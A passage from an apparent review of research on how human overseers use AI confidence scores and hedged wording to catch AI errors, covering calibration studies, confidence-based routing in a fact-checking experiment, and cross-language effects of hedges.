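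Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence (a different c from the threshold) and v is the accuracy a person expects from it, then:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. Someone who takes the scores at face value has a b of 0 and a w of 1. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69, which means they took "20%" to mean 41%, "50%" to mean about 65% and "90%" to mean 89%. They initially trusted the AI too much when it was unsure. After each trial, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to how far v was from the outcome.

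To adjust to an overconfident AI, people mainly have to trust it less overall (a lower b), and most did. When the AI's confidence is reversed, so that higher scores go with more errors, people have to treat a high score as a reason for doubt (a negative w). In that group, 44% never learned to do this, compared with less than 15% who failed to adjust in each of the other groups. Those who never learned it mostly ignored the scores, which was better than trusting them.

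Few overseers work in such favourable conditions. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well (AUROC above 0.99) that an ideal judge could have been correct 97% of the time. Poelitz and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.65 when they asked an older model, GPT-4.1, how sure it was about the puzzle pieces it placed. If an AI is right half the time, an ideal judge using only a score that weak would be correct about 61% of the time, assuming normal distributions. Overseers would also have to learn how the scores relate to accuracy from far noisier feedback, if they received any.

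### When people resist a confident AI

People don't always accept an AI's judgment more often when it states higher confidence. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident were truthful, with help from a fictitious lie-detection AI. The AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Its predictions ran from −50 (very confident that the account was deceptive) to 50 (very confident that it was truthful).

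In lie-detection research by Loconte and colleagues, people followed the more accurate AI more closely. But they departed further from its predictions as its confidence rose, especially when it judged an account deceptive. Their involvement made the AI's judgments worse or left them no better. The researchers suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies, assume by default that others are honest, and dislike accusing anyone.

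Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Someone who answers 10 every time is 5 points away from a prediction of 15 and 35 points away from a prediction of 45, even though they aren't reacting to the AI's confidence. But the scale wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations more than confident judgments of truthfulness. An overseer may hesitate to accept an AI's verdict if doing so means, for example, accusing a customer of fraud, whatever the confidence score.

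### Practised players and professionals

Most participants so far were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players of quizbowl, a competitive trivia game, who competed in teams with AI teammates. On one kind of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

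The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time. Final answers were right 82% of the time, slightly more often than if the team had always picked the better of the two AI answers. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases, and in 3.9% they failed to replace their own wrong answer with a correct AI answer.

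Confidence scores seem to have contributed little to this success. An experienced player listened to recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for their decisions. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of decisions and their own knowledge in 35%, but confidence scores in only 2.2%. Decisions based on the teams' own knowledge were right 92% of the time, compared with 52% for those based on confidence scores.

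The 16 AI systems came from different developers and didn't share a confidence scale, so an answer one system gave with 93% confidence could be less likely to be right than an answer another gave with 87%. In one round, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept it, but would have been wrong if it had switched to the more confident AI's answer.

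These players knew a lot about the questions, could discuss them, and learned which AIs to believe as the tournament went on. Even so, when one AI shared a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues observed the games without varying or hiding the confidence scores, and a score can influence people who never mention it, so the low 2.2% figure doesn't prove that confidence had no effect.

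The best evidence that a confidence display can help professionals comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an automated aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continually updated information about its confidence. Pilots in the second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

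The published summary doesn't separate cases of right and wrong advice, but an earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots does. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports that accurate advice improved pilots' handling of the ice, while inaccurate advice made them handle it worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greatest when the aid told pilots what to do instead of describing the state of the aircraft. Wrong advice evidently did harm that a confidence display might prevent. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could also see how the aircraft responded, which gave them a second chance to notice bad advice that a rater who accepts a wrong date doesn't get.

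The evidence from physicians is less encouraging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports how much physicians trusted an AI that displayed its certainty and explained its diagnoses. Their average trust rating was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Trust varied far more with whether they agreed with the AI, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed, across the phases with and without explanations. Trust ratings don't measure decisions, but these gave no sign that physicians treated low confidence as a warning.

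Other medical studies report responses to right and wrong advice separately, but their figures describe responses to the advice as a whole and can't isolate the effect of a confidence score. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists who were right kept their own answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong. But dermatologists who were wrong also rejected the AI's correct advice 90% of the time, so in these disagreements they were no better at rejecting wrong advice than right advice.

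Errors that the physician shares with the AI are even harder to catch. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020) reports that dermatologists and a melanoma classifier were both wrong in 8% of cases, and that the classifier alone was wrong in another 10%. The dermatologists switched to the correct diagnosis 46% of the time when only they were wrong, but changed their diagnosis only 1% of the time when the classifier was wrong too. They therefore had almost no chance of catching the shared errors, which made up about 44% of the classifier's errors.

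Expertise can give overseers independent evidence about whether an AI is right, which a confidence score does not. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) compared junior and advanced radiology residents who read breast images alongside AI estimates of cancer risk. Advanced residents' median confidence in the estimates was 5 when the AI was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for junior residents. The odds of accepting a wrong estimate were about a tenth as high for advanced residents as for junior ones. The study had only 20 residents, but the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) also cites studies in which experts were less susceptible to wrong advice.

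### When a score adds discernment

Signal detection theory can put a value on a score. If the score and the overseer's own suspicion are independent sources of evidence, with normal distributions of equal spread, an overseer who combines them perfectly has this sensitivity:

combined d′ = √(own d′² + score d′²)

The score's own d′ is √2 × z(AUROC). For a rater whose d′ is 1.09 without the score, the results are:

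| AUROC of the score | d′ of the score alone | Combined d′ | Own d′ at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 1.61 | None, because the score alone does better |

Calibration doesn't appear in the formula, because a rater who knows that an AI adds ten points to every score can correct for it. A rater who doesn't know accepts too many of the AI's answers, as the people with the overconfident AI did when they judged the city photographs. This kind of miscalibration harms oversight by shifting the overseer's threshold for accepting an answer. Poor discrimination limits how much the overseer can gain from the scores, even when that threshold is set perfectly.

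The combined figures are upper limits. If overseers and the AI find the same items hard, their evidence overlaps and the score adds less, as Zhang and colleagues found. In the example of 1,000 answers, the score also does not help overseers find the 40 errors among the 800 answers marked "95%", which they can catch only with their own evidence.

The last column shows how easily a weak score can do more harm than good. With an AUROC of 0.65, the score raises the rater's d′ from 1.09 to 1.22 if they keep checking as carefully as before. But if seeing "92% confident" leads them to look up fewer bridges, enough to lower their own d′ below 0.94, they would catch errors better without the score.

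## Does a language model's wording reveal when it is likely to be wrong?

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence score, so an overseer can judge the model's confidence only from its wording. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" could help overseers find errors, as a good score can. That depends on whether the model hedges more when it is likely to be wrong and on how readers interpret the hedge.

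### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

Suppose someone asks a language model ten times when a bridge opened. It answers 1932 six times and other years four times, without ever hedging. The model's internal confidence in 1932 is about 60%, but its wording expresses near certainty, so a person who reads only "The bridge opened in 1932" might think the model is 95% sure.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) describes two ways to measure a model's internal confidence. On a multiple-choice question with four options, researchers can take the probability the model gives to each option letter as its next piece of text, then rescale the four probabilities so that they add up to 1. The largest rescaled probability is the model's confidence. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, so researchers instead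 measure agreement across repeated answers, as Jain and colleagues did for the confidence figures they showed to raters.

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, but hedges are harder to measure because someone has to decide what number a word like "probably" stands for. Terranova and colleagues showed 80 answers in each of seven languages to native-speaking annotators, who judged from the wording alone the lowest and highest chance the AI seemed to give its answer of being correct. The English speakers' ranges averaged 39% to 61%. For about 11% of the expressions, the annotators' ranges fell into separate groups with no overlap, so two overseers can read the same hedge quite differently.

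Perceived confidence can also mean how sure readers are that the answer is right. This may differ from how sure they think the AI is, because readers have their own knowledge and may be impressed by other features of the text.

### How well stated percentages track accuracy

Current models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. In one of the two test conditions, it gave 123 answers with at least 60% confidence, 118 of them in the 90–100% range. About 22 of those 118 were wrong, as were four of the other five. An overseer who checked only the five answers below 90% would have caught four of the roughly 26 errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one condition and mildly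 overconfident in the other, and its answers were better separated by confidence level.

Newer models aren't always better calibrated, according to *ConfidenceBench* (2026), although calibration generally improves with model size and reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in that test and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, and its stated confidence clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

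For catching errors, calibration matters less than discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro generally stated higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less strongly, and Llama 4 Scout tended to be overconfident on its wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely prone to give in when a user contradicted it, so an overseer who challenges an answer may learn little from the model backing down.

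Stated confidence can be a much worse guide to errors in small models than in larger ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities these models give to their next words separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does, so some of the information an overseer needs is in the model but missing from its answer. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence point in perpendicular directions, which means one can change without the other.

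Terranova and colleagues found a similar loss in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities for the options were the best calibrated measure, and the percentages they stated were the worst. The models favoured multiples of five, and sometimes stated less than 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time. The researchers tested only a few models on open questions, where the internal probabilities lost their advantage. The probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.54 and hedges had 0.49, both very poor.

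### How well hedges match accuracy and internal confidence

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on human ratings to convert hedges into scores from 0 to 100. They then tested models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that were hard for most of the models. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets.

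| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 (0.47) | 0.53 (0.47) | 0.72 (0.43) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 (0.48) | 0.81 (0.34) | 0.81 (0.29) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.49 (0.49) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 (0.30) | 0.70 (0.19) | 0.53 (0.46) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 (0.58) | 0.57 (0.43) | 0.56 (0.68) |

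Without instructions, the wording of GPT-5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick was no better than chance at showing which answers were wrong. One sentence of instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's hedges fairly informative but barely changed GPT-5's. Asking for a percentage worked much better than hedges for GPT-5 and much worse for Claude Sonnet 4, so an employer can't assume that the best format for one model suits another. Because the AUROC figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, some of the improvement may come from models refusing more questions, which leaves fewer errors to catch but doesn't make the remaining hedges more informative.

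A model's hedges could still be useful if it used each one consistently, because overseers could learn, for example, that its "perhaps" always meant 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by checking whether its repeated answers contradicted that sentence, then averaged the confidence across all sentences containing the same hedge.

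GPT-5's hedges kept roughly the same meaning within a dataset. The average internal confidence of sentences containing a hedge predicted the confidence of new sentences with that hedge to within about 11 percentage points, but the error rose to 26 points on a different dataset. Average confidence also varied little from one hedge to another. The standard deviation of these averages was only 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

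Most models' hedges ranked in a fairly stable order across datasets, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they excluded it, Qwen3-32B's average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. An overseer probably learns more from whether an answer contains a hedge than from whether the hedge is "possibly" or "I think".

Even a model with a perfect internal estimate of how likely it is to be wrong might still put that estimate into words badly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system and asked them to choose a description from a fixed list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Most of the models were small, but they included GPT-5.4. The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again,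 but their phrases didn't reliably follow the order of the numbers. They did worse when they had to describe how uncertain the forecast was. Giving them the summary statistics, so that they had nothing to work out, didn't fix the problem.

### Making the wording match

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tried to make models' wording match their internal confidence. They score a response by comparing how decisive each of its N claims sounds with the model's internal confidence in that claim, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

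faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

They then average this score evenly over all levels of internal confidence. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, because its average gap is 0.5. Without instructions, the 16 models they tested averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and most sounded certain nearly all the time. Simple requests to express uncertainty, using the best wording for each dataset, raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62.

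MetaFaith is a method for writing better instructions. The most successful version tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On one set of factual questions, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73, compared with a simple request. Much of the gain came from the hedging examples, since GPT-4o mini still reached almost 0.69 without the description of self-awareness.

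Faithful wording can mislead an overseer because it reflects the model's internal confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. If the model gives the same wrong year every time, its internal confidence is close to 100%, and the faithful answer states that year without hedging. Liu and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between faithfulness and how well internal confidence matched accuracy. Liu and Cohan later found that a prompt of this kind made a model's individual hedges less distinct from one another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the spread fell from 22% of the mean to 15%.

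Tao and colleagues trained a model to hedge instead of instructing it to. They measured how much the answers of a small model, Qwen3-8B, varied across ten attempts at each of 200 SimpleQA questions, and sorted the questions into five levels of uncertainty. Stronger models wrote answers with suitable hedges for each level, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of these examples. On a different set of questions, the AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28, with no special prompt. The gain was much smaller on the remaining SimpleQA questions, where AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58 and calibration error stayed above 0.75. The method can work, but an employer would need to test it on the questions its overseers see.

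### What readers do with "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test of hedging. The researchers asked 404 online workers eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Copilot responses, of which four were right and four were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half the answers, with one group seeing first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" and the other seeing impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge.

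| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| First-person hedges on half | 75% | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 78% | 68% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the answers and increased accuracy compared with no hedges. With impersonal hedges, agreement was also lower and accuracy higher, but not significantly. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones. That 14-point gap was larger than the 7-point gap in the first-person group, where the figures were 73% and 80%.

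Kim and colleagues also report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, in an analysis they describe as exploratory. On a yes-or-no question, a person who gives the correct answer when the AI is wrong has rejected the AI's answer, so their figures convert directly into the signal-detection measures from the first section:

| Answers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
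|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, unhedged | 44% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged | 52% | 11% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged | 33% | 5% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 48% | 17% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

A first-person hedge made people more willing to reject an answer but hardly changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. An impersonal hedge affected their willingness to reject more, and they seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, a hedge gave readers no evidence about which answers were wrong.

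The hedges may still have helped by prompting people to check. In the group that saw no hedges, people rejected 33% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, for a d′ of 0.76. The first-person group did better even on unhedged answers. Its members also reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge that carries no information can therefore improve error-catching if it prompts readers to check a source that does. This comparison between groups is tentative because each had only about 100 people and there were only eight questions. Participants who never saw the AI's answers were still the most accurate, but this AI was unusually unreliable, giving wrong answers half the time.

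First-person hedges also lowered people's intention to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

### Is more hedging always safer?

When an AI hedges on right and wrong answers alike, people reject more of both. Hedging as much as possible therefore takes up a little of their time and also leads them to reject more correct answers.

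Suppose an overseer rejects 30% of an AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right answers when the answers have no hedge. When the answers are hedged, the overseer rejects 50% of the wrong ones and 22% of the right ones. The overseer's d′, which measures how well they distinguish wrong answers from right ones, is about 0.8 in both cases, so the hedge only makes them more willing to reject answers.

| Answers with a hedge | Errors caught, of 200 | Right answers rejected, of 800 |
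|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 |
| 400 at random | 76 | 118 |
| 400, including 160 of the wrong ones | 92 | 109 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 176 |

The overseer catches the most errors when the model hedges every answer, but also rejects 2.4 more right answers for each extra error caught. That ratio is the same when the model hedges at random, and drops to 0.9 when the hedges are mostly on wrong answers.

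If missed errors are much worse than wrongly rejected answers, hedging everything can still be better than hedging nothing. But an employer could get the same result by asking overseers to be stricter. The example also assumes that people would keep reacting to hedges the same way if every answer had one, but they may well stop noticing them.

### The same hedge in different languages

Evidence from Japanese, in which hedges are especially common, fits this worry. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

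People relied more on Japanese openings than on English ones at every level of certainty. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak, but the same readers took those hedges less seriously than English ones. Judging Japanese hedges by English habits would therefore be misleading about how much caution they produce.

Rathi and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions, prompted them to express their confidence in words, and measured how often strongly worded answers were wrong. They multiplied this rate by how often people relied on strong openings to estimate the risk from a strongly worded answer:

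| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's reliance on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk with GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated risk with Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

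These estimates are rough. The multiplication assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one, which is reasonable here only because they never saw the answers. An overseer who sees an answer such as "It's definitely Paris" can notice if it seems odd. The risk is also per strongly worded answer, so it doesn't account for GPT-4o using strong wording less often in Japanese. The reliance figures are best read as a measure of how often confident wording persuades people not to look something up.

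Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones, so removing the confident phrases wouldn't solve the problem. Overseers will also usually see plain statements, because models rarely express uncertainty unless asked.

### Longer explanations

Readers' confidence in an answer also depends on features that aren't meant to express confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. It found that longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Koch's (2026) review, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reports that in experiments with 301 participants, the longer explanations didn't help people tell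 right answers from wrong ones.

If a model writes "I'm not sure, but" and follows it with four fluent paragraphs, the length of the answer may restore some of the reader's confidence that the hedge removed. If the answer later proves wrong, it is hard to fault the model for its length, as it is for an assured tone.

Steyvers and colleagues also rewrote the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment could not help in this way because they were unrelated to what the model was likely to get wrong. The improvement Steyvers and colleagues found was in how confident people felt about each answer, so we don't yet know how many more wrong answers people would reject.

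## What happens when people oversee AI output with confidence on the screen?

In a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for real users and had an AI and paid raters judge whether each was accurate. They used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should rate, and included it among the information they showed people during rating.

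### Using confidence to decide what people check

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict of "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". The researchers based its confidence on agreement among repeated runs, counting only those that passed an automatic format check, about 33 of the 50 on average. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence couldn't fall below 50%.

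Three trained fact-checkers per sentence supplied the correct answers. The AI matched those answers 87.7% of the time. The 475 online raters, working without AI help, matched them 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote of about five ratings.

An employer who had to choose one or the other would pick the AI. Confidence-based routing combines them by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sending the rest to people. With a threshold of 0.62, people rated 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of those, and the people's majority vote on 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain. Its size follows from simple arithmetic:

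gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on it)

Here that is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. Low confidence has to mark items on which people do better than the AI, not just items on which the AI does badly.

Later raters, who could see evidence that the AI had gathered, got 84.5% of the 280 right by majority vote, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The percentages imply roughly these numbers of errors:

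| Sentences | AI alone | People rate the 280 unassisted | People rate the 280 with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 with confidence of 62% or less | 111 | 80 | 43 |
| 1,638 with higher confidence | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| All 1,918 | 236 | 205 | 168 |

More than half of the AI's errors had confidence above 62%, and under this scheme nobody looks at them. Even if people had rated all 280 sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

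Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 after seeing which thresholds worked best on these same sentences, which they call a key limitation. This probably makes the result look a little better than it should, though a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Studies of routing between AI systems give some idea of how well a threshold works on new items. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a cheap AI judge pass its unsure cases to GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, the pair was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 new comparisons. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a failure on one benchmark, where a threshold set on 78 examples passed on only 16% of the items and left accuracy 17 points short. It concludes that setting a threshold requires a few hundred labelled items from the new task.

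The most accurate threshold may also not be the one an employer wants. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, weighs the cost of an undetected error against the cost of human review. Suppose the AI has a probability s of being right on an item and people have a probability h, a review costs r, and an error costs m. Accepting the AI's answer has an expected cost of (1 − s)m, and sending it to people costs r + (1 − h)m. People should therefore get the item when:

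s < h − r/m

If human reviewers would be right 75% of the time and a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, they should review the items on which the AI's chance of being right is below 70%. Reviewers who are no more accurate than the AI aren't worth paying for at any threshold, however much errors cost.

### Ten ways to present the same sentences

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show the people who rate the low-confidence sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unassisted, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. Confidence appeared as a label and a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)", and the researchers told raters to read it as the chance that the AI's verdict was right.

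The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. The change in odds compares raters with the unassisted group on sentences the AI got wrong, which tests for over-reliance in the strict sense.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
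| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Two AI cases for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict (two versions) | No significant change | Higher | Lower, not significantly |
| Verdict alone | No significant change | Higher | Lower, not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | No significant change | Higher | Odds of a right answer 30% lower |
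| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Odds 54% lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No significant change | 84% | Odds 47% lower |

(One figure caption puts the unassisted baseline at 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the separate results for the AI's right and wrong verdicts.)

Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, and raters had to draw their own conclusions from them. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still be sound when the AI's verdict is wrong. However, the p-value of 0.023 comes from one of nine comparisons with the baseline, and the result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence display also did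 significantly better than only two of the other displays, the one showing the verdict with confidence and the one showing two opposing cases.

The opposing cases were a debate without replies, in which one AI output argued for "Accurate" and another for "Inaccurate". The debate caused no over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and that raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display. Some raters may have stopped reading before the end.

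The averages also give rough values for d′, which measures discernment, and c, which measures readiness to accept. People who never saw the AI's verdict count as "rejecting" it if they reached the opposite conclusion.

| What raters saw | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 62% | 29% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 64% | 21% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
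| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | About 45% | 14% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| The same with confidence | About 46% | 16% | 0.89 | 0.55 |

When raters saw only the evidence, they seem to have become better at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they mostly became more likely to agree with it. Their accuracy rose on the 169 sentences the AI had right and fell on the 111 it had wrong. Because the AI was right more often than not, their overall accuracy hardly changed.

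### Was the confidence score to blame?

Over-reliance was statistically significant when people saw the verdict with confidence, but not when they saw the verdict alone. This doesn't establish that the confidence score caused the over-reliance, because a significant result and a nonsignificant one can come from nearly identical effects. The odds of a right answer on the AI's errors fell by 30% with the verdict and confidence, and by between 16% and 29% with the displays that missed significance. Testing the effect of the score itself would require comparing the two verdict groups directly, and Jain and colleagues report no such comparison on the AI's errors.

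In the experiment's fullest displays, which showed the evidence, reasoning and verdict, raters did slightly worse on the AI's errors without the confidence score than with it (54% lower odds, against 47%). The experiment gives good evidence that showing a verdict with supporting material leads people to accept errors, but it doesn't establish whether adding a confidence score makes this better or worse.

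The AI also had low confidence on all 280 sentences. Raters saw scores of roughly 50% to 62%, which were about right, since the AI was correct 60.5% of the time. People therefore over-relied on the AI even though the screen showed that it could easily be wrong. A page of cited reasoning may do more to persuade people than a label like "low (60%)" does to make them cautious, but the experiment didn't separate the two effects. The scores also varied too little to help raters choose which of the 280 sentences to doubt.

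For the same reason, the experiment provides no evidence about confident errors, where a high score could do the most harm. The low scores may have prompted some extra checking. Raters were slower with every display than the unassisted group, and displays with a confidence score seemed to slow them further.

A bonus for accuracy didn't eliminate the over-reliance. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for raters who got at least 80% right. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which suggests that the bonus made them try harder. But raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still had 67% lower odds of a right answer on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus.

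### What changed when raters had practice

The rater pool kept fact-checking for this team and others. In a third wave of experiments, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%.

The evidence display did not measurably help these practised raters. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, significantly lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same display without the confidence score did no significant harm. The earlier caution applies here too. In majority votes on a slightly larger set of low-confidence sentences, the display cut the odds of a right answer by 33% with the score and by a nonsignificant 21% without it. The score seems mildly harmful here and mildly helpful among the novices, so its effect is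 best treated as small or unknown.

The third wave also changes how one should read the 91.3%. The raters who achieved it came from a pool open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unassisted raters behind the 89.3% were doing the task in the first wave. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. When they compared practised raters with practised raters, routing gave these results by majority vote:

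| Who rated the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| People without AI output | 90.3% |
| People with evidence | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| People with all of that and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still added about 2.6 points, while the evidence added 0.2. Practice seems to explain most of the gain that had appeared to come from the evidence. Raters were not assigned to get practice, though, so those who stayed in the pool may also have been better from the start.

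In the third wave, people rated all the sentences, including the high-confidence ones. Those with AI help were more accurate than those without, but neither group was as accurate as the AI. Jain and colleagues report this as overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many of the AI's confident errors people caught.

### A wider range of tasks

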